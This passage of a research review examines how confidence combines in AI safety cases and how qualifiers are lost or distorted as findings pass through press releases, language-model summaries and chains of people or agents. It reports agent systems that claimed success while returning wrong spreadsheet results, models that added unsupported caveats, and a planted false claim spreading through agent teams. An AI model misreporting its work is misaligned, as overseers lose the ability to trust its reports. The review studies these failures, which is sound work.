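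Simpler methods leave these connections out. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried two of them on part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. That part supports a claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. It has seven components, all of which must hold. The product method multiplies the components' probabilities, which is correct if they are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from one. With either method, 95% confidence in the claim requires about 99.3% confidence in every component.

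Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but the sum of doubts works without it. The chance that at least one component fails cannot exceed the sum of the components' separate chances of failing, however they are related, so the method always gives a safe lower limit for an argument of this kind.

If each of the seven components is 95% certain, the product method gives 70% and the sum of doubts gives 65%. But if all the doubt comes from a single cause, so that the components are either all right or all wrong, the correct figure is 95%. Shared doubt raises confidence here because the argument needs every component, and failures that coincide spoil fewer cases. It lowered confidence in the ten tests because only one test has to catch the danger, so the worst case is that they all miss it together. A large safety case probably contains both patterns, and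 an assessor who assumes independence throughout could be too cautious about one part and too confident about another.

Barrett and colleagues consider the simple methods useful when the stakes are low and information is scarce, since a manager can check the arithmetic by hand. Belief networks require more information and computation.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) use separate rules for combining independent and dependent evidence in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With their usual settings, a report with eight observations for a claim and none against it gives a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Ten independent reports like this would raise belief to about 0.98. If the ten reports all depend on the same evidence, the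 analyst averages them and belief stays at 0.8.

Their method also lets an analyst state that a conclusion holds only under a certain assumption, and attach that condition to every later claim that relies on it. Ten papers would then support the claim that the system is safe *if the theory is right*, and a reader would see that all ten depend on the same condition. But the analyst still has to decide which evidence is independent. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that people often wrongly assume independence, for example when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model, and they leave a systematic treatment of dependence to future work.

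Another reply is to rely on fewer, more decisive findings. A single test that missed 1% of unsafe systems would leave a risk of about 1%, much better than ten weak tests that share a doubtful assumption. Checking the assumption could help almost as much. If an experiment cut the chance that the assumption was false from 10% to 1%, the risk after ten passes would fall to 1.1%. No number of additional tests of the same kind could achieve that.

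Bowkis and colleagues agree that a smaller body of evidence is easier to combine, and suggest that agents could condense a large body of research into a few new studies. But if an agent merely selects the most important papers, people have to trust its judgment.

Irving and Jacob Pfau, his co-author on the paper, have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit looking for stronger evidence in mathematical theory. Its founders wrote that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they expect their proofs to cover only simplified cases, so experiments could always add to the evidence. They want to combine theory and experiments because each can screen out mistakes that the other misses.

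The ten-test example supports mixing kinds of evidence. If five tests rested on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being false, the risk after ten passes would fall from 9% to 1.6%. Most of this benefit would disappear if both assumptions were likely to fail for the same reason, as they might if copies of one model had designed all the tests.

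## What a single summary leaves out

Someone who combines ten papers will often work from their abstracts or from summaries written by a language model. Every summary leaves something out, but the harm depends partly on whether the omissions are random. If summaries overstate the breadth of a finding about as often as they understate it, a person who reads enough of them should get roughly the right impression. But if most of them err in the same direction, reading more of them reinforces the wrong impression.

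### From journal article to press release

A university press release briefly summarizes a new study for journalists. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 releases on health-related research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the journal article it described and with the resulting news stories, 668 in all.

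They looked for advice to readers, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about people based on studies of animals, cells or simulations. They counted a claim in a release as exaggerated if it was stronger than any in the article. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, on which "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is stronger than saying that wine is associated with cancer but weaker than saying that wine increases the risk.

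| Kind of claim | Releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| People from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in health news, for which people often blame journalists, was already in the press release. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that about seven in ten news stories with an exaggerated causal claim followed a release that had exaggerated too. This doesn't prove that journalists copied the release, since something in the journal article could have led both writers to the same mistake. The scientists share the responsibility, because most universities don't issue a release without the scientists' approval.

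Exaggeration did not clearly increase news coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015. News stories again followed the releases closely on causal claims and on conclusions from non-human studies, but not on advice. The researchers suspect that the way they defined exaggerated advice may explain the difference. Under that definition, if a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press officer added a warning not to eat too much of it, the warning counted as an exaggeration.

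The share of press releases that exaggerated what a non-human study meant for people fell from 36% to 21%. Between the two measurements, most of the universities had promised to mention animals in press releases about animal research. Some researchers and press officers had previously left the animals out to avoid drawing attention to their laboratories. So at least some of the exaggeration came from a specific motive, and it decreased as that motive weakened.

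Press releases from journals contained less exaggeration than those from universities. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) found exaggerated advice in 23% of journal releases and exaggerated causal claims in 21%. Only about 15% of journal and university releases combined included a caveat about the advice or the causal claim.

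All these rates count only claims that became stronger. They show that exaggeration was common, but not how often a release weakened a claim, so we can't tell from them whether the losses strengthen claims more often than they weaken them.

### Ten language models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, counted changes in both directions. They gave abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals to ten language models and collected 4,900 summaries. They classed a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

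- described a whole category without saying how many ("parental warmth is protective");
- reported a result in the present tense;
- recommended an action.

Other conclusions were cautious. One original abstract concluded that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide was better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people, with no effect on body mass index. The summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for that age group. It left out the dose, the period and the comparison, much as "hospital patients over eight weeks" was left out in the drug panel's case.

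The most quoted result is that three models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases when summarizing abstracts from medical journals. The range covers different models and prompts. Each percentage is the net increase in broad conclusions, so for LLaMA the 73% means that 93 of 100 summaries had a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of the 100 originals.

To see whether the errors lean, we need to know how many abstracts could have moved in each direction. Only a cautious abstract can become broader, and only a broad one can become narrower. The table works this out from Peters and Chin-Yee's counts for a plain request to summarize:

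| Model | Cautious abstracts made broader | Broad abstracts made narrower |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 43 of 92 (47%) | 17 of 108 (16%) |
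| GPT-4 Turbo | 41 of 92 (45%) | 8 of 108 (7%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 of 92 (25%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |
| Claude 2 | 10 of 92 (11%) | 13 of 108 (12%) |

Most of the models clearly tended towards broader claims. Claude 2 didn't, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly did, although 20 broad abstracts are too few for a precise comparison. So the tendency is common, but shortening a text doesn't always produce it.

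Errors that are about equally likely in either direction don't necessarily cancel out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 18% of the cautious abstracts and narrowed 15% of the broad ones, but there were four times as many cautious abstracts, so the number of broad conclusions rose from 20 to 31. When most authors in a field are cautious, such errors will make its literature sound bolder overall.

### Asking for accuracy

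Peters and Chin-Yee also told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. Across the models, this nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek broadened 67 of the 80 cautious medical abstracts, up from 29, and ChatGPT-4o broadened 61, up from 48. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, broadening 8, down from 14. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, helped. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7.

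The researchers compared the models with people, using 100 medical articles that experts had already summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The models' odds of giving a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the experts'. That figure combines GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and leaves out Claude, which had done best on the abstracts. The experts were also specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press officer might well have done worse.

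Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* made some of the study's results sound broader. It states that chatbots were "nearly five times as likely" as people to generalize broadly. The paper has the same wording but gives the odds ratio beside it, which compares odds rather than probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries had one, a little over twice the share.

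### Does a change of tense matter?

For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee also reported each kind of change separately. With every prompt, the number of summaries that broadened a conclusion equaled the number that changed the past tense to the present. Much of the headline result therefore comes from changing "was effective" to "is effective". Someone who considers the present tense the normal way to report science might not be very worried by that.

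A generic is a claim about a whole category with no number attached, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Whether the missing number matters depends on how people read the claim. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople, scientists and two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, to interpret generics. Laypeople judged them more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still.

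A scientist can write "the drug reduces relapse" with the trial's limits in mind, and a patient can read the same words as a promise about patients in general. Those limits are lost even though the wording hasn't changed. A language model that has to explain the sentence starts from an even broader reading than the patient's.

Scientists overgeneralize too. Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* that people generalize from a sample automatically, before considering whether the evidence supports it. Language models may have learned the habit from scientific texts. People who rate models' answers during training may also prefer confident answers that seem widely useful. Neither explains why Claude did so much better than the other models, since its developers presumably trained it on similar texts and also used people's ratings.

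### Newer models

All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Later tests have had mixed results, partly because they measure different things.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether language models preserve the doubt doctors express in medical records. They collected 1,200 passages from hospital records with 9,184 statements such as "possible pneumonia", sorted into five levels of certainty. Three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then summarized the passages for another clinician or rewrote them for the patient. None was its developer's strongest model. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five statements into definite ones. Telling them to preserve uncertainty did not fully solve the problem.

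This is more serious than a change of tense, because a doctor might respond to "possible pneumonia" by ordering another scan but to "pneumonia" by starting treatment. The benchmark included no diagnoses that were definitely present, though, so it couldn't measure how often a model makes a firm diagnosis sound doubtful.

Stronger models may now avoid outright errors but still leave things out. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about cancer research papers without inventing or distorting anything, but they did omit information, and different models tended to omit the same information. Someone who compared summaries from several models would therefore probably not notice the gaps.

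A faithful summary can also repeat a bias in its source. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model judged how strongly papers stated their main result, and it usually rated the claim stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. The test used only one model and one publisher. But many AI tools can read only a paper's abstract, because the rest is behind a paywall.

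Abstracts may be becoming less hedged. *SciZoom* (2026) compares machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Words such as "may", "suggest" and "possibly" became 22.8% less common, while assertive words such as "prove" and "outperform" were about as common as before. One possible explanation is that authors are using models that remove hedges, but writing habits in the field could have changed for other reasons.

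The most recent test found the opposite tendency. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They asked each model to revise a paragraph so that it would hold up under peer review, then counted qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported. In paragraphs analysing results, the human-written originals had 0.04 of these per 100 words, and GPT-6-astra's revisions had 1.30. GPT-6-astra also softened 38% of the original claims and retracted 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%.

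Two doctoral students checked GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers and found that most of its retractions corrected claims the authors had overstated. But most of the qualifications it added gave a careful reader no new information. A summary full of such caveats can also mislead, because readers who have learned to skip them may miss an important one, such as the caveat about the missing patients.

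Whether models added unsupported qualifications depended on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the models added any. When they asked for scientific accuracy without mentioning reviewers, GPT-6-astra added about 80% as many as it did for peer review. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, asking for accuracy led most models to state claims more strongly. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a model can add material when rewriting a paragraph but has to cut when summarizing an article. Still, they show that models can err in either direction, toward too much caution or too much confidence.

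### Summaries of a discussion

A summary of a group's discussion can also leave out the views of people who disagreed. To test this, researchers in 2025 asked 3,000 people for their opinions on ten public questions, such as tipping, vaccination and tariffs. Eighteen language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then summarized up to 300 opinions on each question.

Another 4,500 people rated summaries on several qualities, including how well a summary reflected their own view. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score all the other summaries from 0 to 1. Its scores for how well a summary reflected a person's view correlated at only about 0.5 with people's ratings, so small differences in these scores between language models don't mean much.

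The researchers used software to find minority views, which were opinions unusual for their topic or for their side of the question. Summaries represented these worse than the rest, by an average of 0.036 points. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the difference was about 0.001. The bias appeared in every model but was modest, about half the gap in overall score between the best and worst models.

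They also asked people directly whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's, using a separate group of 1,000 for each of two questions. Summaries of opinions on tariffs represented people who said yes less well than the others, by up to 0.08 points. On how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. The two methods picked out largely different people. One person wrote that tariffs restart conversations about race, which was an unusual opinion, but didn't think it was unusual. People who did think their opinion differed from most had often written much the same as everyone else.

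The order of the opinions made no clear difference, though the researchers had expected that it might. When they gave GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, they found no steady trend in how well the summary reflected comments from the start of the list to the end.

The score for minorities can be lower even when a summary is fair. If one person in ten holds a view, a fair summary might give it one sentence in ten, and that person would still see less of their own opinion than someone in the majority. The random groups show that group size wasn't the cause, but they can't rule out this explanation.

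An average score can also hide the fact that a summary omits a dissent. Suppose ten members of the drug panel rate a summary at 0.8, and the two dissenters, whose objection it leaves out, rate it at 0.2. The average is 0.7, the same as if all twelve had thought the summary fairly good and rated it at 0.7. The ministry would learn much more from seeing the two low ratings.

One way to avoid rewriting people's views is to quote a few of their own statements. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared several rules for choosing them. A consensus rule can erase minorities by design, because it favours statements that everyone can accept. An alternative called justified representation guarantees that if at least *n*/*k* people all approve of the same statement, at least one of them approves of a statement in the summary,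 where *n* is the number of participants and *k* is the number of statements the summary has room for.

When a panel of twelve is summarized in three statements, the guarantee covers groups of four or more, so it doesn't cover two dissenters. The summary would need at least six statements to cover them. Even then, the rule would be satisfied if one of them approved of an uncontroversial statement in the summary, such as that the trial was well run. Hafid and colleagues therefore also required that each statement represent about the same number of people and that the statements not repeat one another. No rule was best on every measure, but theirs best balanced representation and variety when selecting up to about five statements.

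### Counting views before writing

In an ordinary summary, the model decides which views to include and how to word them at the same time, so nobody can check the first decision separately. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, split the work into three steps and tested the method on film reviews:

1. A model reads each review and records whether the critic liked or disliked each of seven aspects, such as the plot, the script and the pacing.
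2. A fixed procedure looks for the set of verdicts that disagrees as little as possible with all the critics taken together.
3. A model turns each verdict into a sentence and then joins the sentences into a paragraph.

The verdicts are settled before the language model writes the summary, so the model no longer determines whose view counts. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including whether they showed that the critics disagreed. On that quality, a small model, LLaMA-3B, scored 1.18 when it had to combine the reviews while writing and 6.42 when the verdicts were already settled. A slightly larger model, LLaMA-8B, rose from 3.25 to 6.79.

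Stronger models gained little or nothing. Qwen3-14B rose from 6.36 to 6.71, and Qwen3-4B stayed at about 6.7. GPT-5 scored 6.66 when it combined the reviews itself, but 5.35 when the verdicts were settled before it merged the sentences. The method seems to make up for a weakness that the best models no longer have, at least with film reviews. It also lets anyone check the count against the recorded opinions, whichever model is used.

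The count can still override a minority. In the simplest form of the second step, which adds up disagreements one aspect at a time, seven critics who liked the plot would outvote three who did not, and the verdict would be "positive". The first step also records that a critic disliked the plot, but not why. Applied to the drug panel, it would store two unfavourable opinions about relapse and leave out the patients who had dropped out of the trial. A system for important decisions would need to store the reason along with the verdict.

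### Which qualifiers go first

None of these researchers counted every kind of qualifier in the same summaries, so any ranking of them is partly a guess. The best evidence is about numbers and the people studied. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, the most common change was from a claim about a specific or counted group to a claim about a whole category. With a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo did this in 51 of 200 summaries. It changed the past tense to the present in 41 and turned a description into a recommendation in five.

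Expressions of doubt are also easy to lose, judging by the hospital records. A good summary will often mention that some people disagreed, but their reasons take more words and are probably cut more often.

To test whether the newest models still lean toward broader claims, someone could repeat Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment with a few changes. The sample should contain equal numbers of cautious and broad abstracts, all published after the models' training ended. About 200 of each would usually be enough to distinguish a model that broadens 20% of cautious claims and narrows 10% of broad ones from a model with no lean. Specialists and press officers should summarize the same abstracts at the same length, and the people classifying the summaries should not know who or what wrote them.

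Each model should also get at least three requests: a plain one, one that asks for accuracy and one that mentions a critical reviewer. If GPT-6-astra broadened claims when given the plain request and added too many caveats when told about the reviewer, the problem would lie as much in the request as in the model. Finally, some of the changes should go to readers making a decision, such as doctors choosing how long to prescribe a drug, to find out which lost qualifiers would have changed their minds.

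## Whether errors grow as work passes through more steps

The drug panel's finding passed through three steps to reach the guideline and lost something at each. A longer chain gives people more chances to make mistakes, but also more chances to notice and correct them. Whether errors grow depends on how often people introduce an error into a correct message at each step and how often they fix a wrong one.

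Call these chances *a* and *b*, and suppose that they stay the same all along the chain. The share of wrong messages then moves towards *a*/(*a* + *b*). If each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error, the share changes like this:

| Chance that a step repairs an error | Wrong after 5 steps | Wrong after 20 steps | Wrong after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 22% | 59% | 83% |
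| 20% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Any amount of repair eventually makes the share of wrong messages level off, but possibly at more than half. The long-run outcome is hard to predict from a short experiment, because after five steps a chain with no repair still looks much like one where a fifth of the errors are repaired.

### People passing on a message

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had 15 chains of up to ten people pass on information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan's benefits and harms, then discussed the chemical with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers transcribed the conversations, identified 61 pieces of information and followed each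 one along the chains.

In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the last, and all three were distorted. Participants also introduced seven new pieces, two of which survived to the end. Across all the chains, the chance that a piece would disappear was highest in the first two positions and then settled at about 20% per conversation. At that rate, about a sixth of the remaining information would survive eight more conversations.

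The chains' versions of the facts also grew less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another at the first position, and 87% was missing by the tenth. People in one chain ended up talking about Greenpeace protests, and people in another about breastfeeding.

The slant of the message was more predictable. In the curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, about 24% of the original number of negative statements remained at the tenth position, compared with only 11% of the positive ones. People who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts, though this link was fairly weak. The researchers also simulated chains of 50 people. When everyone began with the same strong opinion, the message drifted towards that opinion, and by the end the original message no longer affected anyone's view.

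In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether going back to the source would help. They ran 14 chains of eight people who wrote messages about nuclear energy or food additives. The first person read four articles containing equal numbers of positive and negative statements. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches, and in one, the sixth person read the original articles as well as the latest message.

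Rereading the articles made people more accurate. The sixth person distorted 20% of statements in that branch, compared with 61% in the other. But the share of negative statements did not differ significantly between the branches, and for nuclear energy it was still higher than at the start of the chain. With only seven chains on each topic, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. Still, it seems that people can use a balanced source to correct details while keeping the slant of the message they received.

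### Language models in a chain

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran similar chains of 50 steps with six language models. At each step, a model rephrased a text, took inspiration from it or continued it. They measured the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, but not their accuracy.

Perez and colleagues wanted to know whether texts that started out different would become alike. If so, the texts were moving towards what researchers on cultural change call an attractor. To find attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value. For example, if a text's difficulty at the end of a chain is 9 plus a quarter of its difficulty at the start, a text that starts at 20 will finish at 14. A second pass through the chain will bring it to 12.5, and after many more it will settle at the attractor,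 12. An attractor is stronger when the final value depends less on the initial one.

By this method, every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Attractors were weaker when the models only had to rephrase a text, which allows less drift than continuing one. Results after a single step often predicted later results poorly. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's version was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

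A text's length and tone can stabilise while its facts keep changing. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English documents into another language and back up to 100 times, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge what share of the facts in each version matched the original. The documents lost little accuracy per round trip through French or German, but much more through Thai. One news story originally reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000. After 100, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for colliding with a rock.

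In translation chains that mixed several models and languages, the share of correct facts fell to between 5% and 8% after ten rounds and 4% after 100. Errors levelled off only because almost every fact was already wrong. Accuracy was much better when one model translated through French at a temperature close to zero, which makes its output hardly random. It dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, probably because the model had reached a wording that it could translate into French and back without changing it. It then made no new mistakes, but the old ones remained.

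The score is less informative about summaries because it checks only the facts that remain in the text. A version that dropped every qualifier could score well if the rest was correct. The models were also small (seven to nine billion parameters), and today's best models would probably lose far less in translation.

### Ten-minute turns

A later worker on a reasoning task may be able to see that something has gone wrong, unlike a player in a game of telephone. Ought's relay experiment in the autumn of 2018 gave people that chance. In the experiment, 103 volunteer programmers took ten-minute turns on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that checks answers automatically. Each player had never seen the problem before and inherited the notes and code of earlier players.

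The players began 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of work. They spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. But they gave up on many problems early, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Ought did not rigorously compare the relay with solo work, and thought that players might improve with practice. It concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than solo work on this kind of problem. The project's leader later said that there wasn't much to conclude about the larger question of factored cognition.

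In the longest chain, which had 41 players, one line of code handled the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. Any of them could have learned from the website that an answer was wrong, but not which line to fix, and ten minutes was too short to find the bug in a large program. On another problem, the relay's answer was off by only one part in a hundred million, but the problem still counted as unsolved. One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the whole problem.

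Errors can also pass from one summary to the next when a model summarizes its own summaries. In 2021, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarize whole books by summarizing short passages, then summarizing those summaries until only one was left. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the best model's summaries six out of seven and about 15% five out of seven. We can't tell from these ratings how much accuracy changed at higher levels of summary, because a mistake in the final summary could have come from any level.

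EleutherAI measured the effect of depth more directly by giving GPT-3 arithmetic problems with nested brackets. When the model wrote out the steps, its accuracy fell from 66% with one level of nesting to 39% with two and 17% with three. When it gave only the answer, its accuracy was 15%, 4% and 2%, so writing out the steps helped at every depth.

If each extra level had multiplied the accuracy by 66%, the model would have scored 44% and 29% on the deeper problems. It did worse because the steps got harder, and the share of steps with a mistake rose from 34% to 80%. Modern models do such sums easily, but steps could also get harder in a tree of summaries. Someone at the top has to decide what matters in the whole book without having read it, which is harder than deciding what matters in a chapter, as someone at the bottom does.

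### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, worked on each move. Its input was the strategy, the position of every disk and the previous move, and its output was the next move and the new positions.

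For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ),

where *k* is the required lead. If the model errs 1% of the time, a lead of three reduces the error to about one in a million per move, and the system would solve the whole puzzle about 34% of the time. A lead of four would raise this to 99%. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was closer to one in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough. In the actual run, it solved the puzzle without a single mistake.

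Voting succeeded here by keeping errors out. The design could not repair a wrong move that won the vote, because the next copy would have accepted the new positions as given. In the terms used earlier, *b* was roughly zero, but *a* was small enough for the process to succeed over a million steps.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Each move has one correct answer, so the system can count votes by checking whether two answers match exactly. The positions and the previous move are also all that anyone needs to choose the next move, so they are sufficient in something like Fisher's sense, and nothing relevant is lost when one copy hands over to the next. An abstract of a drug trial, by contrast, can't give every reader all the information they need.

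Even in this puzzle, some errors were correlated. A few moves were much harder for the model than others, for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that long or badly formatted answers were often a sign of confusion. For answers longer than about 700 tokens (pieces of words), the error rate rose to around 10%. Discarding such answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

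The researchers supplied the strategy themselves. They leave tasks that need new ideas to future work, since good answers to those may not match word for word. They also acknowledge that a short computer program could solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test reliability over a long task.

Their method divides a task into the smallest possible steps, which can be a bad idea elsewhere. In *SheetMind*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 221 spreadsheet tasks. An agent that could use operations such as "create a chart" completed 55% of them. With only basic operations, such as selecting and writing cells, the same agent completed 8%, slightly less than the 9% it would have scored by leaving the spreadsheets unchanged. The smaller operations gave it more steps to plan and more chances to make a mistake.

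### Teams of agents

Many AI systems now divide work among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements. Mistakes in the record of the agents' work multiplied 17.2-fold when the agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work before combining it.

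These factors can't describe how often teams failed to complete their tasks. If a single agent fails 10% of the time, a team can't fail more than ten times as often. Results on whole tasks depended mostly on the kind of work. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, so each team member had a smaller share and used some of it on messages.

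*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of why checking helps. In it, *n* workers do separate parts of a task, each with the same small chance of error, and any uncaught error ruins the result. The team is at most *n* times as likely to fail as a single worker. If a coordinator catches a fraction *d* of the errors, the limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*). A coordinator that caught about 74% of errors would account for the difference between 17.2 and 4.4. The model assumes that workers err independently, which is doubtful when they are copies of the same AI model.

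Agents that read one another's messages can also spread errors. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in teams of agents and tracked how many came to rely on it. By the end, 82% to 100% of the agents relied on it, depending on how the team was organized. Because the claim was planted, the experiment doesn't show how often such errors arise naturally.

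Xie and colleagues model how a false claim spreads with an equation like those used for infectious disease. In it, β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading a message that relies on it, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round. While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If everyone reads messages from three others, ρ is 3. In the team where agents exchanged messages as equals, β was about 37% and δ only 2.5%, so the claim would have spread even if each agent had read messages from just one other. δ was at most 2.5% in every arrangement, so agents almost never corrected themselves.

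The inequality applies only when messages circulate. In a one-way chain, ρ is zero, but an error can still reach the end, as the 41 programmers found.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that stronger models are less likely to catch one another's mistakes. It reports that groups of large models reached near-total agreement and corrected hardly any errors, while small models stayed more independent. One explanation it gives is that stronger models write more persuasive justifications, so the other models defer to them. Strong models would often agree anyway because they are more often right, but this doesn't explain why they left the errors in place.

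Dividing the work can still make errors easier to see. In the spreadsheet tests, adding a manager that split each task into parts did not significantly improve accuracy. But the system reported success and returned a wrong result on 25% of tasks, down from 33%. Most of the difference came from tasks that the system now reported as unfinished, which makes users less likely to rely on a wrong number.

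Chen and colleagues also added a checker, which raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points when it checked whether each action had achieved its own purpose. A different version checked whether the whole subtask was complete. It rejected the work 76% of the time, and 95% of those rejections followed an action that had run successfully, usually because later steps remained. The agent then repeated work it had already finished.

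### What would settle the question

Adding steps is safe when each hand-over keeps everything the next worker needs and a check can find the faulty step. The Towers of Hanoi task met both conditions. The relay programmers could reliably check the final answer but couldn't locate the bug, and the people discussing triclosan couldn't recover what earlier speakers had left out. Repeated attempts also help, but only if they don't all fail together.

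Open-ended questions usually meet these conditions only in part. A reviewer with the drug trial's records could restore the qualifier "hospital patients over eight weeks" at any step, but one who had only the abstract could not restore the reasons for the dissents. Errors would probably level off for some qualifiers and keep growing for others. None of these experiments measured both rates on open-ended questions.

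A suitable experiment would start with about 100 such questions. For each one, specialists would prepare a file of evidence and list the qualifiers that could change a reader's decision. People and current language models would then work through the questions in chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. The total working time would be the same for every length, so that a long chain couldn't do better just because more work went into it.

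The researchers would compare several arrangements:

- each worker sees only the previous worker's message;
- each worker can also consult the evidence;
- a checker compares every message with the evidence before passing it on;
- several different models attempt each step, and a judge decides which of their answers agree.

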